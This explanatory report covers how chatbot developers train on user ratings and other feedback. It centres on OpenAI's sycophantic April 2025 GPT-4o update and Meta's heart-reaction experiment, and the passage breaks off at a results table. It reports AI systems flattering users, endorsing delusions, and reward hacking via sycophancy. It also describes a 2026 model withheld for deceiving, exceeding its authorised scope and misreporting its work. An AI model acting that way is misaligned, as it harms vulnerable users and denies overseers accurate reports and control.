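# Using feedback from end users to adjust deployed AI models, and the design flaws it can cause or miss

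## How users' reactions are collected and used to change a model

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developer first pre-trains the model by fitting it to an enormous body of text, then post-trains it to give useful answers by showing it examples of good answers and grading the answers it writes. Most of the human grading has come from paid raters, who compare answers according to written guidelines. Once the product is released, its end users also react to what it writes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 700 million users in July 2025, sending 18 billion messages a week. Companies collect some of their users' reactions and use them to change the model.

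### Kinds of signal

An explicit rating is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs up, a thumbs down or a heart. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 popular products with AI features and found that 32 asked for feedback, most often as a thumbs up or thumbs down. These ratings are easy to interpret and cost the company almost nothing, but users rarely give them. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers using an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks, and the developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. For chatbots in general, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1–3% of users, and Meta's experiment with heart reactions relied on an even rarer signal.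 Asking for ratings more often can make people less satisfied with the product.

Implicit signals are behaviour that the developer reads as a judgement, such as copying an answer, keeping a suggested code edit or coming back the next day. They require no extra effort from the user, but they are hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes a public website where an AI system comments on research papers. Users voted on 2.5% of the 27,587 comments and marked nearly twice as many, 4.9%, as resolved. But they resolved 41% of the comments they had voted down, against 24% of those they had voted up. Some users seem to click "resolved" to get rid of a comment they disagree with.

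The absence of a reaction is even harder to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) model copying as a product, Y = Y\* × T, where Y is 1 if the user copied the answer, Y\* is 1 if the user liked it, and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that. A copy means that both Y\* and T were 1, but the lack of one could mean that the user disliked the answer, or liked it and had no use for a copy. Suppose a factual answer and a piece of friendly conversation each please 80% of readers, and half of the pleased readers copy the factual answer but only one in twenty copies the conversation. The copy rates would be 40% and 4%, even though readers liked both equally. Wang and colleagues propose jointly estimating the chance of liking and the chance of acting, so that uncopied answers no longer count as failures. They tested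 the method on existing ratings after hiding some of the reactions, so the paper doesn't show how well it works on real logs.

Other behavioural signals have their own limitations. The rate at which users accept suggestions works well for autocompletion, as Nam and colleagues point out, but a chat often contains nothing to accept. Return visits can only be measured later, and they don't show why users came back or stayed away. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and webcam-tracked gaze of paid volunteers reading pairs of answers. With those traces, their model picked the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% from the text alone and 50% by guessing.

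Users also give feedback in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, distinguish four kinds of critical reply: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, says so and supplies the correction, or asks for something that was missing. Estimates of how common feedback is vary widely. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, sorted the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and classed 26.5% as renewed attempts carrying some feedback and only 1.25% as praise. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a count, also over about a million ChatGPT conversations, in which fewer than 4% of conversations contained any feedback, some of it just the word "wrong". The definitions probably explain the gap, because Jin and colleagues include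 users who merely add a detail to their request.

At this scale, only another language model can read the messages, and the results depend heavily on the classifier. Google's classifier found some sentiment in about 8% of messages, more than thirteen times as many as had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, and it agreed with human readers on 75% of a sample. It found roughly seven negative messages for every positive one. Chatterji and colleagues, using OpenAI's own classifier on ChatGPT conversations, found the reverse, with good interactions more than four times as common as bad ones by July 2025. Programmers are demanding users, but even ChatGPT's technical conversations had 2.7 good interactions for every bad one. Much of the difference must come from whether a message like "now label the axis" counts as a complaint. A satisfaction level read from text therefore means little by itself,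 and a change in that level is more informative if it is measured the same way both times.

Complaints and public posts are slower and scarcer, but much more informative, because the user explains what went wrong. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic thanked people who had used its feedback command or posted reproducible examples online for making it possible to find and fix three problems with its coding tool. Handling complaints takes staff time, and early ones look like noise. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, reports of worse answers in August 2025 were at first hard to tell from normal variation, and the company opened an investigation only when they kept coming. Privacy is another obstacle, because engineers have limited access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, a point the programmer Simon Willison (2025)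 highlighted from the same account.

The kind of problem also affects which feedback channel people choose. Frik and colleagues gave 13 eBay users imaginary faults to report. Those with an unhelpful answer readily used the thumbs buttons. Some of those with a harmful answer skipped the buttons and searched the menus for a way to report it or for customer support. A count of thumbs down may therefore understate the failures a company most wants to know about.

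### Who responds, and why developers listen

Most users do not rate responses, so those who do are a self-selected group. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may over-represent conversations that went very well or very badly. Sharma and colleagues point to research on feedback between people, who give detail only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. In *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu report a May 2023 survey of 526 people about giving feedback on ChatGPT. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men, but the sample came from AI forums and a paid survey panel, so these figures may reflect who answers surveys as much as who rates responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu also argue that the thumbs buttons limit what users can express, because they invite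 quick individual judgments of performance and give users no way to discuss anything with each other.

Praise can also reward a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts behind praised answers were slightly more toxic than average, and inspection showed that some users were congratulating the model for complying.

Developers still want the feedback because it is cheap, keeps up with what people currently ask, and comes from real use. Search engines and recommender systems learned from clicks for the same reasons long before, and Meta tried user feedback on its early chatbot BlenderBot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue against relying on paid raters because raters apply guidelines that researchers wrote, so training on their verdicts aims at what researchers think users want. Users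 also often know whether an answer helped with the task they were doing, while a rater typically judges an isolated prompt.

A company can tell raters to check the facts and ignore charm, and it can audit their work, but it can't give users such instructions. Nam and colleagues note that a user may be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is plausible but subtly wrong.

### What one thumbs down can change

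Suppose a man asks a chatbot to review his plan for a café, and it points out that the rent is higher than the revenue he expects. He presses thumbs down. The company's log records the conversation and the negative rating, but not his reason. He may have pressed it because the sums were wrong, or only because he didn't like them.

The developer might use the mark to train a reward model, a second model that predicts a judgement. For each rated answer, the reward model outputs a probability p that the user gave a thumbs up. The penalty is −log p if the user did and −log(1 − p) if not, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated, which is its main advantage when users rate so few. The developer then trains the chatbot's model with reinforcement learning. The chatbot's model writes answers to a prompt, the reward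 model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, usually with a further penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The café owner's rating ends up making the chatbot slightly less likely to produce whatever his answer had in common with other disliked answers.

User feedback can improve a model. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI trained reward models partly on users' reports of false answers, and that these reward models made GPT-4 less prone to invent things than its predecessor. Reward models can also learn from users without feedback buttons. *WildReward* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on ordinary conversations matched or beat conventional ones on standard tests.

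A developer can skip the reward model and train directly on the rated answers, making liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. Jin and colleagues do this with pairs of answers. They take an answer the user objected to, have a model rewrite it to address the objection, and train towards the rewrite and away from the original. Each training step increases the model's preference for the rewrite over the original, measured relative to a frozen earlier copy of the model. The rewrite requires a specific objection, such as "You left out the summer trade", because a thumbs down alone doesn't identify what to change.

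In an A/B test, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes help compare versions of a model rather than train it. The company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs votes, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The café owner's vote counts against whichever version he was given. Such tests need a lot of traffic, because at the Google developers' rate 100,000 turns would yield about 600 votes. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't show what people who never vote think of the answers.

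Employees who read the conversation have more options, such as writing an offline evaluation, a test on fixed questions that every new model takes before real users get it. Here the test could be a set of flawed business plans, to check that the model finds the flaw in each. OpenAI decided to add tests for flattery after its GPT-4o update of April 2025. A reward model can also serve as an offline evaluator by predicting how users will react to a version they have not seen, and Han and colleagues used theirs this way. Unlike a reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, an employee can decide that the answer was right and the user's rating was misleading.

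The company can also edit the system prompt, the standing instructions it sends to the model with every message. An edit needs no training and takes effect quickly, but even one new line can cause problems. After weeks of testing without finding a problem, Anthropic added a line to make its coding tool less wordy. It withdrew the line four days after release, when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

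If an update goes badly enough, the developer can roll it back to the previous version. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 took about 24 hours. A rollback removes the whole update, including whatever was good in it. Retraining is normally slower than a rollback, although Cursor has retrained its coding model on user behaviour every few hours.

### Adding several scores together

Developers rarely train on user approval alone. The criteria OpenAI lists are correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answer. Each can supply a reward signal, which is all or part of the score that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase. A simple way to combine the signals is to multiply each by a weight and add the results.

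Which answer scores higher can depend on the weights. In the café example, with invented numbers, a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal, which stands for quality as paid raters judge it, and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is approval's share of the total weight, the candid answer's total is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w, or 0.8 − 0.4w, and the flattering answer's is 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 0.6 + 0.3w. The totals are equal when 0.7w = 0.2, or w is about 0.29, and the flattering answer scores higher when w is above that.

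| Approval's share of the weight | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Training pushes the model towards candour when approval has less than 29% of the total weight and towards flattery when it has more, even though the answers themselves are the same. A developer can cross this threshold without changing the main signal's weight. If that weight stays at 1, adding approval with a weight above 0.4 gives approval more than 29% of the total.

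Developers find tolerable weights by trying several. Han and colleagues kept the weights for helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and ran versions with predicted hearts weighted at 0, 0.1 and 0.3. They also suggest replacing plain addition with a rule that rewards approval only when the helpfulness score is already high. With a threshold of 0.7 on that score, the flattering café answer would get no reward for approval, whatever the weight. But if the paid raters also favor flattery, the answer may still clear the threshold.

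Approval is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for benefit to the user, which is what the designer wants. The two often go together, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. Reward hacking is raising the score in a way that does not serve the purpose the score was meant to measure. When approval is part of the score, one form of reward hacking is sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Sycophancy can develop without anyone at the company wanting it.

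The developer may not notice the flattery if nobody measures it. A system is within bounds when every quantity its developer measures is acceptable. With approval at 30% of the weight, the café model could easily be within bounds, because approval has gone up and a main score of 0.6 may still be good enough to pass. The model still has a design flaw, which is a fault in what the developer trained it to do. The complaints to Anthropic in August 2025 were instead caused by infrastructure bugs, which kept the system from doing what its developer had built it to do.

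## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version scored well in the company's tests and pleased the users who tried it before the full release, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later described what happened inside the company in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, after the newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

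### The new reward signal

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For such updates, engineers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate it. Candidate changes for the April update included fresher data, a new way of using feedback, and changes to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

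The feedback change made thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings an additional reward signal. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. Yet OpenAI's first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described learning from thumbs ratings as a normal part of shaping its models. Both accounts can be true if the ratings had influenced earlier versions less directly.

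OpenAI said that its main reward signal had been limiting sycophancy, and that the April changes together weakened that signal's influence. As in the café example, adding a new signal can reduce the main one's influence even if the main one stays the same. OpenAI acknowledged that users' ratings sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

To explain that bias, Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. A paid rater has no stake in hearing a stranger's business plan praised, whereas a user who presses a thumbs button is usually judging a verdict on his own plan. Interconnects calls the question understudied, so this mechanism is plausible but not established.

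The role of user ratings in the update's sycophancy is less clear than most accounts suggest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams examined the update's components and identified one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's own early assessment was broader. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it individually, but several of them may have combined to make the model sycophantic. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

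Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects remarks by OpenAI staff that suggest another possible cause. Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it incorporated user feedback. The system message probably doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI rewrote it first and still replaced the model afterwards.

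Engineers could separate these causes by retraining the model several times, leaving out one of them each time. OpenAI reported no such comparison. There is good evidence that the ratings contributed, since both the company and its employees named them. But nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the same model trained without them would have been mildly sycophantic or not sycophantic at all.

### What the checks showed

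OpenAI had four kinds of check for an update like this one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
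| Expert spot checks | How the model comes across to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in the Model Spec, its published rules for how they should behave, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A test for sycophancy would not have been hard to build. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

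OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly concerned people who set out to do harm, not users who ask for an honest opinion of their own plans. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (the confident invention of facts), but it used them more to track progress over time than to stop a launch.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the version it released. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes, narrowed them to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some ChatGPT users. The standout was a version known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Return visits mattered a good deal to the company by then. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had introduced systematic measurement of usage in early 2023, although some colleagues did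 not see why usage mattered.

HH still had to pass what the company calls a vibe check, an informal trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team told the newspaper that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

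OpenAI's account of this stage is milder than the newspaper's. It said that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. If so, the specialists noticed a problem but didn't identify it as sycophancy, as the newspaper reported they had. The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results, but then OpenAI's reporting process failed as well as its tests.

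OpenAI now had to weigh good test results against its team's sense that the model felt wrong. It said it launched HH because of the positive signals from users who had tried it, and it later called this the wrong decision. The decision was more defensible at the time than it looks now. Such an impression has no score or threshold, and specialists in tone could easily object to something that most users like. If a company let a few employees' taste overrule its users every time, it would have little reason to run A/B tests.

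But the A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained HH partly to earn thumbs up and then compared it with other versions partly by counting them. HH should do well in that comparison whether or not its answers are good for people. The testers' impression was vague, but OpenAI had not trained HH to please them. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule that impression on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B results.

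According to Georgetown Law's brief, OpenAI was cutting back on safety when it launched the update. The company had dissolved a safety team in May 2024, and in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had substantially reduced the time and resources for safety testing. The brief concludes that OpenAI released the update prematurely. That may be right, but more time on the existing tests would not have helped much, because none of them measured flattery and OpenAI overruled the people who did notice a problem.

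### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change fairly subtle, so its release notes contained little information. Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users immediately began complaining and posting conversations in which ChatGPT called them geniuses or praised terrible ideas. When one asked mockingly about opening a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's brief collects more worrying examples. When a user reported that he had stopped his medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT said it was proud of him for speaking his truth. Another user said that after an hour's conversation ChatGPT was insisting he was a messenger from God. These are users' own reports,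 and some users were plainly trying to provoke a silly answer. But someone who asked the same thing in earnest might well have received the same reply.

OpenAI watched early usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished on Tuesday 29 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams behind ChatGPT met on the Monday in an improvised war room in San Francisco to work out what had gone wrong. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

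OpenAI later said that, besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. The company also said it had not fully recognised how many people were now using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier.

### What users caught and what they missed

The users who preferred HH in the test and those who later forced its withdrawal were reacting to different things. An A/B test averages over everything people ask, so it can miss serious failures in a small share of conversations. Suppose that 99% of conversations are ordinary requests, and that a warmer tone raises approval of the answers from 80% to 82%. In the other 1%, someone brings up a delusion or a reckless plan, and approval falls from 80% to zero. Overall approval still rises, from 80% to about 81.2%.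 These numbers are invented, and they make the harm easier to detect than it may be in practice, because a person whose delusion the chatbot has just endorsed may well press thumbs up.

Public complaints are not averaged across users, and a single shocking conversation can reach millions of readers. Those readers are judging flattery aimed at someone else. If Interconnects is right about why users reward flattery, they should be much better at spotting it than the person it was written for. The complaints also came from users whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal. OpenAI did not publish the ratings that HH received during its few days of full release, so the typical user may have continued to like it.

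The rollback did not remove the problem, because the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which covered both GG and HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG because going further back would have lost its improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced", which was true compared with HH.

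Users were much better at catching the jump in flattery with HH than the flattery already present in GG, probably because people notice a sudden change in a product they use daily, and they had already got used to GG. Companies are prone to the same mistake because an A/B test compares a new version with the current one. If the current version is already too flattering, a new version that is equally flattering will look fine.

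Some of GG's users had already sent OpenAI praise that was in fact a warning sign. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. They wrote that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman passed the emails on, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that this brought the new behaviour to the company's attention. The senders were so pleased that they would probably have given those conversations a thumbs up if they had rated them, and their frequent returns would have counted as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. OpenAI was also not searching conversations for signs of distress. Its investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and material involving child exploitation.

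The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One man in New York came to believe he was living in a simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto thought he had discovered a formula that would break the internet. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August.

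The April update cannot account for most of this. HH was fully available for only a few days, while some of the people in the newspaper's cases talked to ChatGPT for weeks or months. Raine's conversations about suicide began before HH was released. GG, with its general tendency to agree, is a more likely contributor, but there were others. After the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, which is a separate fault from training on ratings. The newspaper's cases have no comparison group, so they show that such crises occurred but not how often ChatGPT caused them.

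After August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations to estimate how many people might be at risk. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. The figures don't show how many of these people the chatbot made worse and how many were already ill and happened to use it. Some mental-health professionals told the newspaper that OpenAI might be understating the danger, because 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking.

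An earlier study raises doubts about return visits as a measure of success. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 recruits to use it daily for a month. The researchers had suspected that the humanlike voice mode would affect users' mental and social outcomes, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so the finding does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. Even so, a company that measures success by return visits would conclude that it was serving these users especially well.

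### The promised reforms

OpenAI promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It had made the wrong decision in that situation with HH. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment directly. These volunteers are likely to resemble the vocal users who caught the problem with HH, so the plan may be more useful than another A/B test of the same kind.

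In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to change how it used feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", having concluded that it had paid too much attention to immediate reactions. Whether this works depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Users who tested HH came back more often, so a measure based on return visits would have favoured it.

Georgetown Law noted in a July 2025 brief that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The first published figures came with GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default on 7 August 2025. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary, quotes OpenAI's results. On a fixed set of messages chosen to elicit flattery, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o 0.145, where lower means less sycophancy. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common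 for free users and 75% for paying ones.

The A/B figures matter more than the offline score because OpenAI had admitted that its April test lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. It was now measuring sycophancy directly in live conversations, not only whether users were pleased. The reduction of about 70% was relative to GPT-4o, however, so some sycophancy remained. *GPT-5s Are Alive* counts the change as a large improvement in the short run, given how blatant the flattery had been. In the longer term, it worries that training against flattery that a test can recognise may teach a model to flatter in ways people don't notice, which would be more dangerous.

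A second update followed on 3 October. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and had cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. It also created new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which had still been a research topic in April.

There is some outside support for the claim that GPT-5 was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at recognising mental-health problems and more specific in its advice, but unable to pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. That gap is serious because many of the newspaper's cases involved such conversations. Some users still complain of flattery. In TechRadar's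 *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter tried to provoke it in five ways and came away with a different impression, but five attempts by one person are too few to settle the matter.

### Users ask for the old model back

Many users disliked the safer model, GPT-5. When OpenAI released it, the company also removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and users quickly objected, according to the data-labelling company Surge AI. They found GPT-4o personable and engaging, and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Some told OpenAI that they felt as if they had lost a friend.

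Turley quickly backed down. In the interview *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, he said that withdrawing GPT-4o without a transition had been "a miss" and that paying subscribers on the Plus plan would get it back. He was also surprised by how attached people had become. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people deserve at least several months to move from one model to another, except where a model poses a catastrophic risk. This is a reasonable way to treat people who have formed a bond with a product, but it also means that a company that has made a model too agreeable may be unable to withdraw it quickly without hurting the users who depend on it most.

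The complaints were partly about a lack of warmth, which a chatbot can offer while still telling someone that his rent is too high. A stiff manner does not make a model honest, either. But a thumbs down does not show whether the user disliked the model's coldness or its candour, so a company that trains on such votes to restore warmth risks bringing back the flattery too.

Commercial pressure also pushed OpenAI in this direction. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four people who saw the message. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month Altman wrote that the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems and could now relax some restrictions. Users could choose among personalities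 such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly", and Altman promised erotic conversations for adults.

OpenAI later halted the erotic version indefinitely. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, describes concern among employees and investors about minors and unhealthy emotional dependence, and says the company wanted long-term research first. So OpenAI has not given users everything they might like. Offering a choice of personalities is also safer than retraining the default model on everyone's votes, because one person's taste for warmth no longer changes the answers others get. But it gives less protection to a vulnerable user who picks the friendliest setting.

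### How OpenAI uses ratings now

OpenAI has said less about its use of ratings since then. In August 2025 it wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people liked an answer in the moment. It did not say how it weighted feedback or whether the thumbs signal was still part of the reward.

OpenAI kept learning from users. GPT-5 consisted of a fast model, a slower one for harder problems, and a router that chose between them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and whether answers were correct. This use of feedback is more limited than the April reward signal, because the router only chooses which model replies and does not affect what that model writes. The router also learns from correctness as well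 as approval, but if one model were more flattering, users' preferences could still lead the router to send it more conversations.

OpenAI also uses feedback in its planning. It said on its podcast that a main goal of GPT-5.1 had been to address what users disliked about its predecessor, GPT-5. When feedback is used this way, people can decide which complaints to act on.

### A launch that OpenAI stopped

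In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. It had planned to launch the model in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). The company confirmed the cancellation on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

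*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) identifies the two tests in which the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. One examined whether it stayed within its authorised scope, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. GPT-6 Astra had set a fairly high standard. OpenAI had published a new set of alignment tests with it, which examine whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, and had reported that it was better than an earlier model at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

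The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest sign that the reforms of 2025 changed OpenAI's decisions. When HH launched, the company used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but by September 2026 a bad result could stop a major release. Still, the decision was easier than the one about HH. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed tests that produced scores, whereas the case against HH rested on a few specialists' impressions, and test users preferred HH. The failed tests also did not concern sycophancy, so the cancellation is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI would treat another flattering model.

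User feedback would have been a poor way to find the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone who asks a model to do a long task often relies on the model's report of what it did. If the report is false but plausible, the user has no reason to complain and may well press thumbs up.

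## Meta's experiment with heart reactions

OpenAI never published a comparison between its April 2025 model and the same model trained without user ratings. Han and colleagues at Meta ran a similar comparison on their own chatbot, Meta AI, and published it in May 2025, within weeks of OpenAI's rollback. They trained three versions of one model, changing only how much users' approval counted in the reward, and then gave all three to real users.

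### Why hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to attach a heart to it. About one message in a thousand gets one, but Meta has enough traffic that this still produces enough hearts to train on. Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as positive or negative, and linked to whether people keep using the product. They admit that people often choose a signal based on "vibes" at first and check it afterwards.

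To check whether reactions were linked to continued use, the researchers compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active between days 8 and 14. They controlled for how many prompts each user had sent that day and how many images the user had generated. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, equivalent to a chance of about 52% instead of 50%. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

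This is weak evidence for training on hearts. Ten percentage points is a hundred times the average heart rate. If the measure is hearts per message, then even the largest gain in the experiment, from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. That estimate also assumes hearts cause people to return, but the people who give them may be the sort who would have come back anyway. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists in online experiments, most of whom expected this bias whenever a company links early behaviour to later behaviour without an experiment. For example, people with more free time use a product more now and are also more likely to be using it next month. Holding first-day activity constant removes some of the bias, but probably not all.

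### From hearts to a reward

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on one million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's reply, and a label for whether the user had given the reply a heart. A random million would have included only about 1,000 hearts, so they oversampled them to get 100,000. The other 900,000 replies counted as negative examples, although most of those users had probably not disliked anything. Because of the oversampling, the reward model's output is not the true probability of a heart, but it is still useful for ranking replies.

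Given one reply with a heart and one without from a set of 5,000 later conversations, the reward model would rank the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. But the two replies usually come from different conversations, and a heart may be a reaction to something earlier in the chat. Han and colleagues worried about this and tested it on a public dataset in which people had compared two answers to the same prompt. They discarded one answer from each pair and trained on the rest as separate likes and dislikes. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on full pairs. This supports the method, but it is less reassuring about hearts, because people in the public dataset were always judging an answer, while users may send a heart as a friendly gesture at the end of a chat.

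The rest of the reward came from two other reward models, one that predicted which answers paid annotators would find more helpful and one that penalised unsafe answers. Their weights always added up to 1. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the "moderate" one (about 9% of the total weight) and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one (about 23%).

In each training step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest. Han and colleagues had each reward model grade answers to its own set of prompts, instead of adding up three scores for every answer as in the café example. The hearts model graded answers to messages from real users, and the safety model graded answers to attempts to provoke harmful responses. This may have made the goodbyes described below easier to learn, because an answer with a high hearts score did not also need a good helpfulness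 score.

### What happened in the live test

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The figures below for hearts and goodbyes come from live use or the chatbot's replies, and those for helpfulness and safety come from offline evaluations.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
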